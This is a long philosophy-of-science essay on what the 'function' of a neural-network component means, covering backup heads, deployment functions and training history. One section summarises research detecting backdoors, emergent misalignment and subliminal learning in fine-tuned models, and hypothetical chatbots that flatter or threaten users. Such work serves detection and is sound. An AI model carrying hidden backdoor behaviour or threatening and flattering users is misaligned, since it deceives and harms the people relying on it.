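The condition that counterweights maintain may be a limit on the model's confidence. It is unlikely to be the right answer, since many counterweights make the right answer less likely when nothing is wrong. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression makes the model's probabilities match its accuracy better. If counterweights do something similar, they should oppose a signal more strongly when it is stronger than normal. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this, since they only weakened or reversed the signal. If the prediction is correct, counterweights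 regulate confidence, and the repair of answers after an ablation is a by-product.

The backup heads are a better candidate for regulating the answer itself. Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that each layer refines a draft of the prediction it receives from earlier layers. An early component might signal that a name needs copying, and the first head able to copy it would do so and cancel the signal. Without that head, the signal would remain and a later head would respond. In support of this, they found that backup heads start copying names when they receive the vector that normally goes to the name movers. Some heads also contribute less when researchers add the head's own output to its input, as if the copying were already done. But induction heads don't seem to have backups, so any regulation of this kind probably covers only some functions.

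It is also unclear why training would produce backups, since nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates sometimes break a component, which would make it useful for others to be able to take over. That would give backups a selected-effects function, but nobody has shown that such breakages happen often enough for training to favour backups.

### Correction through the model's own text

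A model that writes a long answer can respond to its own output, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this to recover from a disturbance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked a model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and added the pattern for an unrelated feature to its activity at every token. When the feature was for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to write about standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability, although the pattern was still being added.

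This resembles what Nagel described, because something offsets a disturbance that is still there. But the correction rarely works. McKenzie and colleagues set the disturbance so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In 4,877 trials, the model restarted and improved its answer 3.8% of the time. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. In 7,892 trials without a disturbance, the models never restarted.

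The model's corrections seem to depend mainly on the text it has already written. An undisturbed model restarted even more often when the researchers gave it an off-topic beginning to continue. Some components also contribute, since setting 26 features to zero reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. We could say that these features have the function of helping to keep answers on topic, but the model usually fails to maintain that condition.

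### What a small ablation effect shows

Self-repair makes ablation a poor measure of how much a component does. The three name movers normally do much of the copying, yet ablating only them lowers the lead by 5%, which could suggest that they hardly matter. A component may even perform a whole task and still make no difference when ablated, if another can replace it completely.

Researchers can combine interventions to find out which situation they are in. They can measure a component's direct effect as well as the effect of removing it, hold the later components at their normal output, or ablate possible backups at the same time. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other heads by how much more each one then mattered. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared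 with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model.

Neuroscientists have used the same approach. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had. When they silenced both sides, activity didn't recover during the delay before the movement. It took both results to show that one side can restore the other.

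The problem is less serious for researchers who only want to know which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones tend to stand out. Researchers may still wrongly include or leave out borderline components.

### Whether a deployed model maintains itself

Even if backup heads regulate the model's answers, they don't keep the model in existence. The file that contains a name mover's weights stays unchanged if the name mover stops copying, whereas a heart that stops pumping dies along with the body. A deployed model therefore doesn't meet the organisational account's first condition. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, would exclude it for a similar reason. They define a function in terms of the physical work by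 which an organism resists its own decay. Running a model doesn't preserve the chips it runs on and, if anything, wears them out.

A defender of the organisational account could reply that developers and users are part of the system. A company trains the model and runs the servers, and users' payments for good answers keep both the company and its servers going. A head that copies the right name therefore helps to maintain the organisation that keeps it running. Its contribution is tiny, but a single liver cell also contributes very little to the body.

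This reply produces a loop, but the functions it assigns are odd. A component that makes a chatbot flatter its users would have flattery as its function if flattered users were more likely to keep paying. People now keep copies of GPT-2 small largely because researchers like to study it, so its name movers would help to maintain it mainly by being interesting to study. The same head would have a function in a copy that people use but not in an identical copy that everyone has forgotten.

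The goal-contribution account avoids these results because it doesn't require a part to maintain the system that contains it. Dong and Piccinini allow tools to have functions when they serve the goals of the organisms that use them. On this view, a name mover has the function of copying names if it regularly helps people write what they want, and it fails when it doesn't copy a name they need. The standard of failure comes from the users' goals, so the model doesn't have to regulate anything.

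## The case for design and use: a part's function comes from what people use the model for

If users' goals set the standard for a network's components, the components get their functions much as the parts of a watch do. A mainspring's function is to drive the hands because a watchmaker put it there to do that. *dialogue on what it means for something to have a function* gives the similar example of a hammer, which is for hitting nails because people made it for that.

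In philosophy, an artefact is something people make for a purpose. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several accounts of what gives an artefact its function: its designers' intentions, its users' practices and goals, its causal role in a larger system, or its history of selection and use. On all of these accounts, the function of a watch's mainspring is to drive the hands. The watchmaker meant it to drive them, the owner relies on it to, it does, and watchmakers kept fitting mainsprings because earlier ones had worked.

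The specific functions of attention heads are harder to explain by design and use. Engineers designed attention heads to carry information from one position to another, so all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have that intended function. But no engineer intended a particular head to copy names, since the copying developed during training. Users' intentions can't directly give the head that function either, because most people who ask a chatbot to draft a letter don't know it contains attention heads.

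### Whether engineers' ignorance rules out intended functions

The philosopher Clint Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions that come from intentions. According to Iwan Williams's summary of the argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, such functions would require engineers to have beliefs about how the components work, but engineers lack these beliefs.

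A well-known theory of artefact function, the ICE theory of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, shows why beliefs might matter. Roughly, someone can ascribe to an artefact the function of doing φ only if:

- they believe that it can do φ, and that using it as planned achieves the user's goal partly for that reason;
- they can justify these beliefs, for example from physics or from what the maker told them;
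- the people who devised the plan chose the artefact because it can do φ, and explained to others how to use it.

A watchmaker can easily meet these conditions for a mainspring. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, nobody met them for a name mover head, because nobody knew the model had one.

But if a function depends on what people believe about a component, the name mover heads can't have had the function of copying names before Wang and colleagues identified them in 2022. Oddly, the discovery may then have helped to create the function it seemed to reveal. Hurshman could reply that the researchers discovered a causal role, which the heads had all along. That seems right, but we can't tell from a head's causal role when it is doing its job badly.

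### Functions that nobody had in mind

Williams, who presented the paper at the philosophy and psychology conference ESPP (2026), accepts that engineers know little about the components. But their intentions for the whole system can still give the components functions, by way of two definitions:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by doing F.

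Only the definition for systems mentions what people intend. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if the company trained it only to predict the next token. Whether and how a component contributes to that function doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the component.

Williams gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. In 2017, geologists traced this durability to minerals that form plates inside the concrete and stop it from fracturing. The Romans did not know about these plates. Yet Williams argues that the minerals had the function of forming them, because this is how they helped the concrete withstand the sea, which is what the Romans wanted.

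The example is good evidence against requiring beliefs about components, but someone who prefers selected-effects functions could also accept it. If Roman builders kept a recipe because their earlier harbours had lasted, the minerals are in later harbours partly because of what such minerals did in earlier ones. The two accounts differ only about the first harbour, whose minerals would already have had a deployment function but no selected-effects function.

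Williams thinks an account of functions should meet three requirements to help decide what a model's internal states represent. One is that it should supply norms, which causal roles do not, so that a component can do its job badly. Deployment functions supply norms because people intend the chatbot to answer correctly, and this standard also applies to the components that help it do so. A component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is therefore malfunctioning.

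The account should also allow for misrepresentation. Suppose the function of a component in a recipe assistant is to carry information about whether a dish contains grapefruit. If it activates for a dish that contains only grapes, it fails to contribute to what people use the assistant for, and it misrepresents the dish.

Selected-effects functions also meet both of these requirements, so Williams's case for deployment functions depends on the remaining one, explanatory relevance. Interpretability researchers usually want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They therefore care about how components contribute to the tasks people use a model for now, which may not be the tasks that shaped it. Kästner and Crook similarly think society needs to understand networks' functional organisation for purposes such as safety.

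This account fits some interpretability research better than the rest. Ding and colleagues trained small networks to add on a clock face, and nobody needs them for arithmetic. We could say that the researchers designed the networks to add, but then the deployment function is the same as the training task, and explanatory relevance gives no reason to prefer one account to the other. It gives a reason to prefer deployment functions mainly when people use a model for something other than its training task.

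### A chatbot that repeats a common falsehood

Suppose a model learned only to predict text, and one of its components becomes active in passages about animals. The component raises the score of the word that most often comes next in such passages, such as "legs" after "A spider has eight".

Now take "A goldfish can remember things for about three". Goldfish can in fact remember things for months, but many people believe that they forget everything within seconds. Suppose that 80% of the training passages containing these words continue with "seconds" and 20% with "months". If the model gives "seconds" a probability of q and "months" the rest, its average loss on the next word is

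L = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of "seconds" (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |

The loss is lowest when q, the probability the model gives the mistaken word, is 0.8, the same as the share of passages that contain the mistake. If the model would otherwise give the two words equal probabilities, training favours a component that raises q to 0.8. A component that instead raised the correct word's probability to 0.8 would nearly double the loss compared with equal probabilities.

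A company then deploys this model, without further training, to answer factual questions. When someone asks how long a goldfish can remember things, the component makes the model more likely to answer "seconds". Whether the component is working properly depends on what we base its function on.

| Text so far | Word the component favours | Judged by training history | Judged by deployment function |
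|---|---|---|---|
| "A spider has eight" | "legs" | Works | Works |
| "A goldfish can remember things for about three" | "seconds" | Works | Malfunctions |
| The same words, after someone alters the component | "months" | Malfunctions | Works |

If training kept the component because it helped to predict what people write about animals, then it is doing that when it favours "seconds" as the length of a goldfish's memory. But when people use the model to answer factual questions, the component contributes by supplying facts about animals. It does this for spiders, and presumably for most other animals, but not for goldfish. So the component may correctly represent what people write about goldfish if we judge it by its training, but it misrepresents how long goldfish remember if we judge it by its use.

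The second verdict depends on the component being useful most of the time. Suppose another component is active only in sentences about the memory of goldfish, and always makes the answer "seconds" more likely. It never helps the chatbot to answer correctly, so by Williams's definition it has no deployment function and can't malfunction. Developers would still want to remove it, because the chatbot gives a wrong answer.

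The name mover that stopped copying after a company rounded off its weights raises a similar problem, because it no longer contributes to anything people use the model for. We can call it malfunctioning only by citing what it did in an earlier version of the model or what it does in other copies. Deployment functions don't depend on training history, but we may need some history of this kind to count lasting damage as a malfunction.

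If the company had first trained the model further to give accurate answers, the two standards would probably agree about goldfish, unless the people who rated the answers shared the mistake.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, doubts selection-based theories of representation for language models because of this gap between language and the world. Cojocariu argues that the theories' credibility comes from their application to animals, which evolved to do things like feed and flee. A frog that keeps mistaking specks of dirt for flies goes hungry, but a model selected for producing adequate language can do well while being wrong about goldfish. Cojocariu thinks only organisms connect with the world in the way that representation requires, and so probably wouldn't accept deployment functions as a replacement.

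### A new use for the same network

A quiz company might use the same model to write plausible wrong answers, and "seconds" is a good one. The component that malfunctioned in the factual chatbot now works properly, although the model's weights are the same. If a function is a fact about a component, it seems strange that using the model for something else can change it.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes the same problem for a thermostat. A metal strip inside it bends as the room warms, and it measures temperature because people put it there to do that. If they used the thermostat for something else, the strip would seem to lose this function, though it would bend exactly as before. The strip represents the temperature for us, which may be different from representing it independently of any user.

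The best reply is that a standard can start to apply to a thing without changing it. A kitchen knife doesn't get blunter when a surgeon picks it up, but it is too blunt for surgery. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a view on which two artefacts with the same technical function can be different kinds of artefact if people judge them by different standards in different settings. The component does the same thing in the network for both customers, favouring the same word just as strongly. Only the judgement of how well it serves a purpose changes.

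This reply seems right, but it means that "the component is malfunctioning" is incomplete until someone specifies a use. Both customers can use the same weights at the same moment, so the component can be working for one and malfunctioning for the other. These two judgments are consistent, just as a coat can be too large for one person and too small for another.

A part's function is less clear when people want incompatible things from a model. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give honest advice, and a swindler uses it to write fake investment offers. Williams's definition counts both purposes, because it covers what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A component that produces fluent sentences has a function relative to both. A component that makes the model refuse to write the offers has a function relative to the company's purpose but not to the swindler's, since it contributes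 nothing to the fraud. The definition gives no rule for deciding which purpose determines what the chatbot is for.

One way to settle this comes from the philosophy of law, where some writers treat laws as artefacts. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) discusses Kenneth Ehrenberg's distinction between a design function and a use function. It reports that even those who usually take an artefact's proper function to be its design function accept that use can replace that function over time. On that view, one swindler wouldn't change what the chatbot is for, but it could become a quiz-writing tool if most customers came to use it as one. This makes functions more stable, but someone has to decide how much use is enough. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *P1 Programs*, describing an area of research that includes Williams, still lists as an open question how far users' and designers' intentions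 shape the functions of components.

### Whether the norm explains anything

Williams's definition of a component's function adds only one condition to Cummins's, that people want the system to do what the component contributes to. To explain how the chatbot comes to answer "seconds", a researcher would trace how "goldfish" and "remember" activate the component and how its output changes the scores. This explanation doesn't need to mention that the company wanted a true answer, and the network would produce the same answer if the company had wanted a false one.

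De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, suggests how to answer this objection. An explanation of how an artefact works doesn't have to cover the artefact's norms, because a separate theory of function, such as the ICE theory, can do that. An engineer can explain why a bridge carries traffic by citing its cables and the forces on them, and somebody else can explain why it ought to carry traffic. So the norm doesn't have to improve the explanation of how the chatbot works, provided it serves some other purpose.

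Knowing what people use a model for also lets us identify which of its many capacities to analyse. This partly answers the complaint that causal roles are too easy to assign, because few people use a model to produce a final vector of a certain length. It lets us identify failures too. A list of everything a component does would include favouring "seconds" after one prompt and "legs" after another, without marking the first as a mistake. Once we know that people use the model to answer factual questions, we have a reason to investigate why it favours "seconds" instead of "months", and to look for other prompts where the common answer is false.

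Deployment functions poorly explain why a component is there. An abstract in the European Congress of Analytic Philosophy's *ECAP12* (2026) proposes that proper functions have three hallmarks: selectivity, normativity and an "existence-link", a connection with why the thing exists. The component that favours "seconds" was in the network before anyone deployed the model, so its usefulness to customers can't explain how it got there. Its usefulness might help explain why the company keeps the model running, but the company keeps or deletes the whole model, including any components that only make the answers worse.

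## Does training history add anything the finished network does not show?

A program that fills a file with random numbers could, by a very unlikely coincidence, reproduce every weight of a trained model. The two models would give the same output for every prompt and respond identically to every ablation. On the causal-role account, their components would have the same functions, and if people used both models for the same purpose, the components would also have the same deployment functions. On the selected-effects account, the accidental model's components would have no functions, because training did not select them for their effects.

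Given the weights and the prompt, training history makes no further difference to how the model produces its answer. History may still explain why a component is there. It may also help indirectly in explaining how the component works, if knowing how it developed shows researchers that they have misunderstood what it does now. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a branch of research into how circuits work, how they formed, and which other circuits they competed with and replaced.

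*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers can save every weight, activation and gradient from a training run. Biologists cannot record the evolution of the heart in such detail.

### The prinia's egg

The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one bird to the next. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that the markings help a prinia tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. European scientists had assumed that the markings were camouflage. Both ideas could explain why the eggs are speckled, but camouflage doesn't explain why the markings differ between birds.

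Naomi Saphra tells this story in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* to criticise research that examines only fully trained models. In an earlier essay, *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she argues that if we ignore how a system developed, we can't easily tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. A component may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost its original function, or it may be a side effect of training that never had one. Saphra thinks vestigial components are likely in language models because early and late training are so different. At first a model predicts words mostly from the few words just before them, and it learns grammar later, so a component that helped at the start may be of little use by the end.

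Ablation doesn't fully resolve this worry. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra imagines a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. As with the silenced region of the finch's brain, the damage may come from disturbing other parts. The neuron could even be vestigial, no longer doing anything useful but still needed because later parts had adjusted to its output.

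Saphra concedes that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron becomes active when some property is present. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before Darwin, although Saphra's list of organs with an obvious purpose also includes the mistaken idea that the brain is for cooling. Saphra also concedes that watching a model train isn't enough to establish what causes what, because causal claims require interventions.

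With these concessions, Saphra's argument is more modest than her remark to Quanta Magazine that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent. Wang and colleagues worked out much of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" without examining any earlier version of the model. But their suggestion that the negative name movers are there to stop the model from being too confident is an untested explanation of why those heads exist, and Saphra's objection applies to it.

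She gives an example of how earlier checkpoints (saved versions of a model from during training) can prevent a mistake. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starts, and the finished models fell into distinct clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. Training seemed to have got stuck in different places, but one cluster might instead have consisted of slower models that would have joined the other with more training. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it over time, though some others moved to the better cluster. Nobody could have ruled out the slower-models explanation from the finished models alone.

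### Attention that follows grammar

BERT is a language model that fills in missing words. In "The bird ___ nests", one attention head attends from the gap mostly to the subject, "bird", and another mostly to the object, "nests". According to *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, two groups discovered such heads in 2019, and one group found that removing them harmed the model more than removing other heads did.

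Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues then measured how closely attention followed the grammatical links between words in 25 separately trained copies of BERT. This measure did not correlate significantly with how well a copy predicted missing words or did on a test of grammar, so the attention pattern seemed unimportant.

Their results from training were different. About 20,000 steps into training, the attention pattern appeared abruptly as the loss dropped steeply, and scores on the grammar test jumped immediately afterwards. The researchers then retrained BERT. When they suppressed the pattern, it never appeared and the model stayed poor at grammar throughout training, while encouraging it made both the pattern and the model's grasp of grammar come earlier.

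The retraining is good evidence that BERT needed the pattern, or something closely tied to it, to become good at grammar. The 25 finished copies may have differed too little for a correlation to show. Without the training history, someone might have wrongly concluded from those copies that the pattern didn't matter for grammar.

Finished BERT may no longer use the pattern. Saphra compares this possibility to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the finished model. For example, they could make a head attend to the wrong noun and check whether BERT then chooses a verb that agrees with that noun.

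The order of events also matters to the presence question. Better scores on the grammar test can't have first strengthened these heads, because the scores improved only after the pattern had formed. If training selected the pattern for anything at that point, it was for whatever lowered the loss, which may have been something simpler, such as guessing a verb from its subject.

Induction heads are a clearer case, because the component and the ability seem to appear together. In a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, described by Kendiukhov, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. Earlier text lowered a model's loss by less than 0.15 nats before the change and by about 0.4 nats afterwards. (Lowering the loss by 0.4 nats makes the right token about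 1.5 times as probable on average.) We would expect this timing if training strengthened the heads because they copy, although the timing alone can't rule out a common cause.

### Neurons that matter only at first

Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to the others. Researchers had found that ablating many of these neurons in a finished network did not make it much less accurate. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why these neurons exist, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*.

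They trained a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave each neuron a selectivity score at every epoch, meaning every full pass through the training images. If a is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and b is its average activity for all the others, the score is

(a − b) / (a + b)

A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a neuron that responds only to cats scores 1.

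Selectivity rose sharply in every layer during the first epoch. It then fell quickly in the early and middle layers over the next few epochs, though not to zero. It stayed high in the last layers, which determine the predicted class.

Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers also reduced accuracy more in the first epochs than later, although this trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing neurons at random did about the same damage throughout training, and always more than removing the selective ones. So even early in training, the selective neurons weren't the most important ones in those layers.

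Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in these layers during training. A strong penalty from the start made the network significantly less accurate. When they introduced the same penalty after one to five of the 90 epochs, the network was almost as accurate as one trained without it. When they applied the penalty for only the first few epochs and then removed it, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs.

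Preventing selective neurons from developing improves performance at most when the suppression is mild, though Saphra told Quanta Magazine that it improves performance. In smaller networks, earlier experiments with a weaker penalty sometimes improved accuracy slightly, and in ResNet-50 the weakest penalty made little difference. The strong penalty did real harm if it was applied from the start of training.

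Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in early and middle layers are vestigial. They speculate that the young network behaves almost like a single layer, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut. This would explain why the selective neurons are there, but they say they don't know how selectivity helps training. A strong penalty on selectivity might also disrupt the first epoch for some other reason. Encouraging selectivity didn't help either, and both interventions made the network predict some classes too often for the first few epochs, which suggests that any interference at that stage is risky.

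Training history adds less to the question of how the finished network operates. Experimenters had already found, by ablating neurons in the finished network, that selective neurons in these layers mattered less than randomly chosen ones. Without the history, however, they could not explain why a network would contain neurons that did so little.

### Features that last

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that two features can look alike in a finished language model but differ in importance, and that their training histories reveal the difference.

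The researchers used two models from Pythia, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training. They trained new sparse autoencoders on four layers of each model at seven checkpoints, from before the first step to the last (step 143,000). They counted features at successive checkpoints as the same feature if they were active on much the same tokens (a correlation of at least 0.5). They called features that stayed stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start "carriers", and the carriers together a "scaffold". The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger had 49. Most of these existed by step 1,000, when the smaller model was still very bad at predicting text.

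Stecher and colleagues tested whether carriers matter more than other features by ablating all the carriers at once and measuring the increase in loss. For comparison, they ablated a similar number of features from two other groups. Features in the first group had not persisted but, like the carriers, had many narrower features nested under them, meaning features active mostly on a subset of the same tokens. Features in the second group had nothing nested under them.

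| Features ablated together | Increase in loss, Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Increase in loss, Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Many features nested under them, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| No features nested under them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Carriers had the largest effect in both models. The increase of 0.90 nats is large because it makes the right token about 2.5 times less probable on average. But the intervals for the first two groups overlap in the smaller model, so only the larger model provides clear evidence that persistence itself matters. In the larger model, features with nothing nested under them mattered more than the non-persistent features that were supposed to rank above them.

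The role of the important carriers is also unclear. In the smaller model, 32 of the 51 had reasonably convincing labels, such as words that open a sentence with a contrast. Ablating those 32 together raised the loss by only 0.001. Nearly all of the effect came from the other 19, which respond to inputs such as fragments of Chinese characters and symbols for unreadable text. In this case, persistence would have misled a researcher who used it to decide which readable features to trust.

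Stecher and colleagues say that a snapshot of the finished model isn't enough to tell carriers from similar features. That seems too strong, because they measured the increase in loss on the finished model. Anyone who had ablated the same 51 features together would have got the same result without knowing their history. They used the history to pick those 51 from 2,408 active features, and that is useful because nobody can test every group of that size.

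Another of their experiments shows that a feature's early history can be a poor guide to its present job. A carrier is active on much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end, but the vector it adds to the stream changes a great deal. When the researchers gave every carrier in the smaller model its vector from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the carriers. This may be partly because the later layers had also changed and no longer responded to the old vectors. Either way, an early description of which tokens activate a carrier would still be roughly right at the end of training, but an early description of its output could be badly wrong.

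Stecher and colleagues suggest that the training text selects the carriers. In the smaller model, 43% of the most broadly active quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter. The researchers think broad features survive because they receive updates from more contexts. If so, a feature might last because it is often active, whatever it does. To give carriers selected-effects functions, someone would have to show that they lasted because of what they contributed, and the researchers call their evidence correlational.

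### Functions older than the behaviour

Fine-tuning gives researchers a short piece of history that they can study with only two snapshots, the model before and the model after. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The models had acquired their unusual behaviour in one of three ways:

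- a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general;
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait.

They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

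Suppose a fine-tuned chatbot threatens its users, and a researcher finds a neuron that promotes threatening words. If the researcher studied only the chatbot, they might conclude that fine-tuning built a neuron for threatening people. If they also studied the original model, they might find that the neuron already promoted the same words in crime fiction, and that fine-tuning only made it active in conversations with users. They would then have to mention crime fiction when answering the presence question. The neuron may affect later layers in the same way in both models, so the answer to the operation question would change mainly in its account of when the neuron becomes active.

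If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing functions, a researcher can start with labels from the original model and look for neurons whose activity or weights differ in the fine-tuned one. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to build methods for finding a hidden behaviour from the weights.

Some of a network's training history can be detected in the finished model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activity even on the first few tokens of random text. When researchers added this shift to the model's activity, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning material. They could therefore identify the subject of the fine-tuning without seeing the training text, although they needed the original model for comparison. The shift shows what a model was trained on, but not which components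 training kept because they were useful.

### One skull from two histories

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that do the same thing but have very different histories. Each network draws the same picture of a skull. Given a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, the network outputs that pixel's colour. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so its entire behaviour is visible at a glance. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

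The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made altered copies of the networks that generated them. Users chose whatever looked interesting, without setting out to breed a skull. Over many generations, the networks gained new neurons and connections as well as new weights.

For the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The image it produced looked identical to the original.

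The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the skull becomes symmetrical only at the output.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and another made the skull wink, but the picture remained recognisably a skull. In the other network, changing any single weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way and almost always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print but published the full set, and they saw a similar contrast when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

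We can reasonably say that a particular weight in the Picbreeder network controls the height of the mouth, but no weight in the other network seems to have a function we could describe so simply. No test of the networks' outputs could have revealed this difference, because both networks give the same output for every input.

The comparison shows that behaviour alone can't settle how a network works, but it doesn't show that settling this requires the network's history. Anyone with the two finished files could draw the neurons' pictures and change the weights without knowing where either file came from. History helps explain why the networks differ. Users may have preferred pictures whose altered copies were also attractive, and a network that stores the symmetry once will produce more of those. Gradient descent only had to match the present picture, so it didn't favour networks whose pictures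 would change gracefully when the weights were altered.

That explanation is plausible but untested. Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in many ways besides lacking a fixed target. People chose the pictures, and the network's structure grew along with its weights. The researchers found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, but all of these networks are tiny compared with a language model. To isolate the cause, someone could breed networks with the same program but always choose the picture closest to a fixed image of a skull. If those networks were also patchworks, the fixed target would be a better explanation than gradient descent.

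### Taking away the supposed reason

Most of these findings bear on the presence question. The study of BERT comes closest to changing an answer to the operation question, because it gave researchers a reason to think the grammatical heads might matter after results from 25 finished models had suggested they did not. Even in that case, researchers could confirm what the heads do now only by intervening on the finished model.

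None of the experiments quite tests why a component is there. Chen and colleagues suppressed the attention pattern, and Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity, which can show that training depended on a component. To show that a component persisted because of a particular benefit, researchers should remove that benefit while leaving the component free to form.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports a similar case in birds. When species with intricately marked eggs spread to islands without cuckoos or cuckoo finches, they lost the markings over many generations. Nothing prevented the birds from laying marked eggs, but the markings were no longer useful. Their loss is strong evidence that these parasites were the reason for the markings.

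A similar experiment could settle whether training shaped the date neuron to predict years after dates or to handle numbered headings, because the two explanations imply different results. Researchers could train 20 small models on ordinary text, then train them again from the same random starting weights on each of three altered versions of that text. The first version would omit years after dates, the second would omit numbered headings, and the third would omit both. Other text would replace what was removed, to keep the length the same.

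| Why the neuron forms | No years after dates | No numbered headings | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps to predict years | Doesn't form | Forms | Doesn't form |
| It helps with headings | Forms | Doesn't form | Doesn't form |
| Either benefit is enough | Forms | Forms | Doesn't form |
| Some other reason | Forms | Forms | Forms |

The neuron would probably form in only some of the 20 models, perhaps 17 in one case and 4 in another, so a single retrained model wouldn't be enough.

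Researchers could use the same models to test whether how the neuron works is a separate question from how it formed. Suppose the neuron forms whether or not the training data contains numbered headings. Researchers could give both sets of models "The treaty was signed on 4 May", ablate the neuron, and trace which later components respond to it. If the results matched, the headings would make no difference to how the models predict the year. If they differed, the headings would have led to a different mechanism, but researchers would have found that mechanism by examining the finished models.

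They could also vary the timing, as Ranadive and colleagues did, by waiting until the neuron had formed before removing the years that follow dates in the training data. If the neuron then faded, its usefulness for predicting years had been maintaining it. If it stayed, they would need to ablate it to find out whether it served another function or was left over.

Studying training history is feasible for small models, but hardly anyone can do it for the largest. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share training checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model.

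## Can different functions be assigned to the same network equally well?

Most experiments on a component's function test whether the proposed function fits, not whether another function would fit equally well. If incompatible accounts of one network all pass the same tests, passing them doesn't show which account explains what the network does. This problem goes further than Hempel's functional equivalents, because it can remain even when researchers can see all the network's weights.

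### Thousands of accounts of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival accounts of the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise.

They compared two ways of explaining a network's behaviour. Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for the prediction of "Mary". Others start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry it out.

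For the circuit-first route, Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates (simple operations such as AND and OR). The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.
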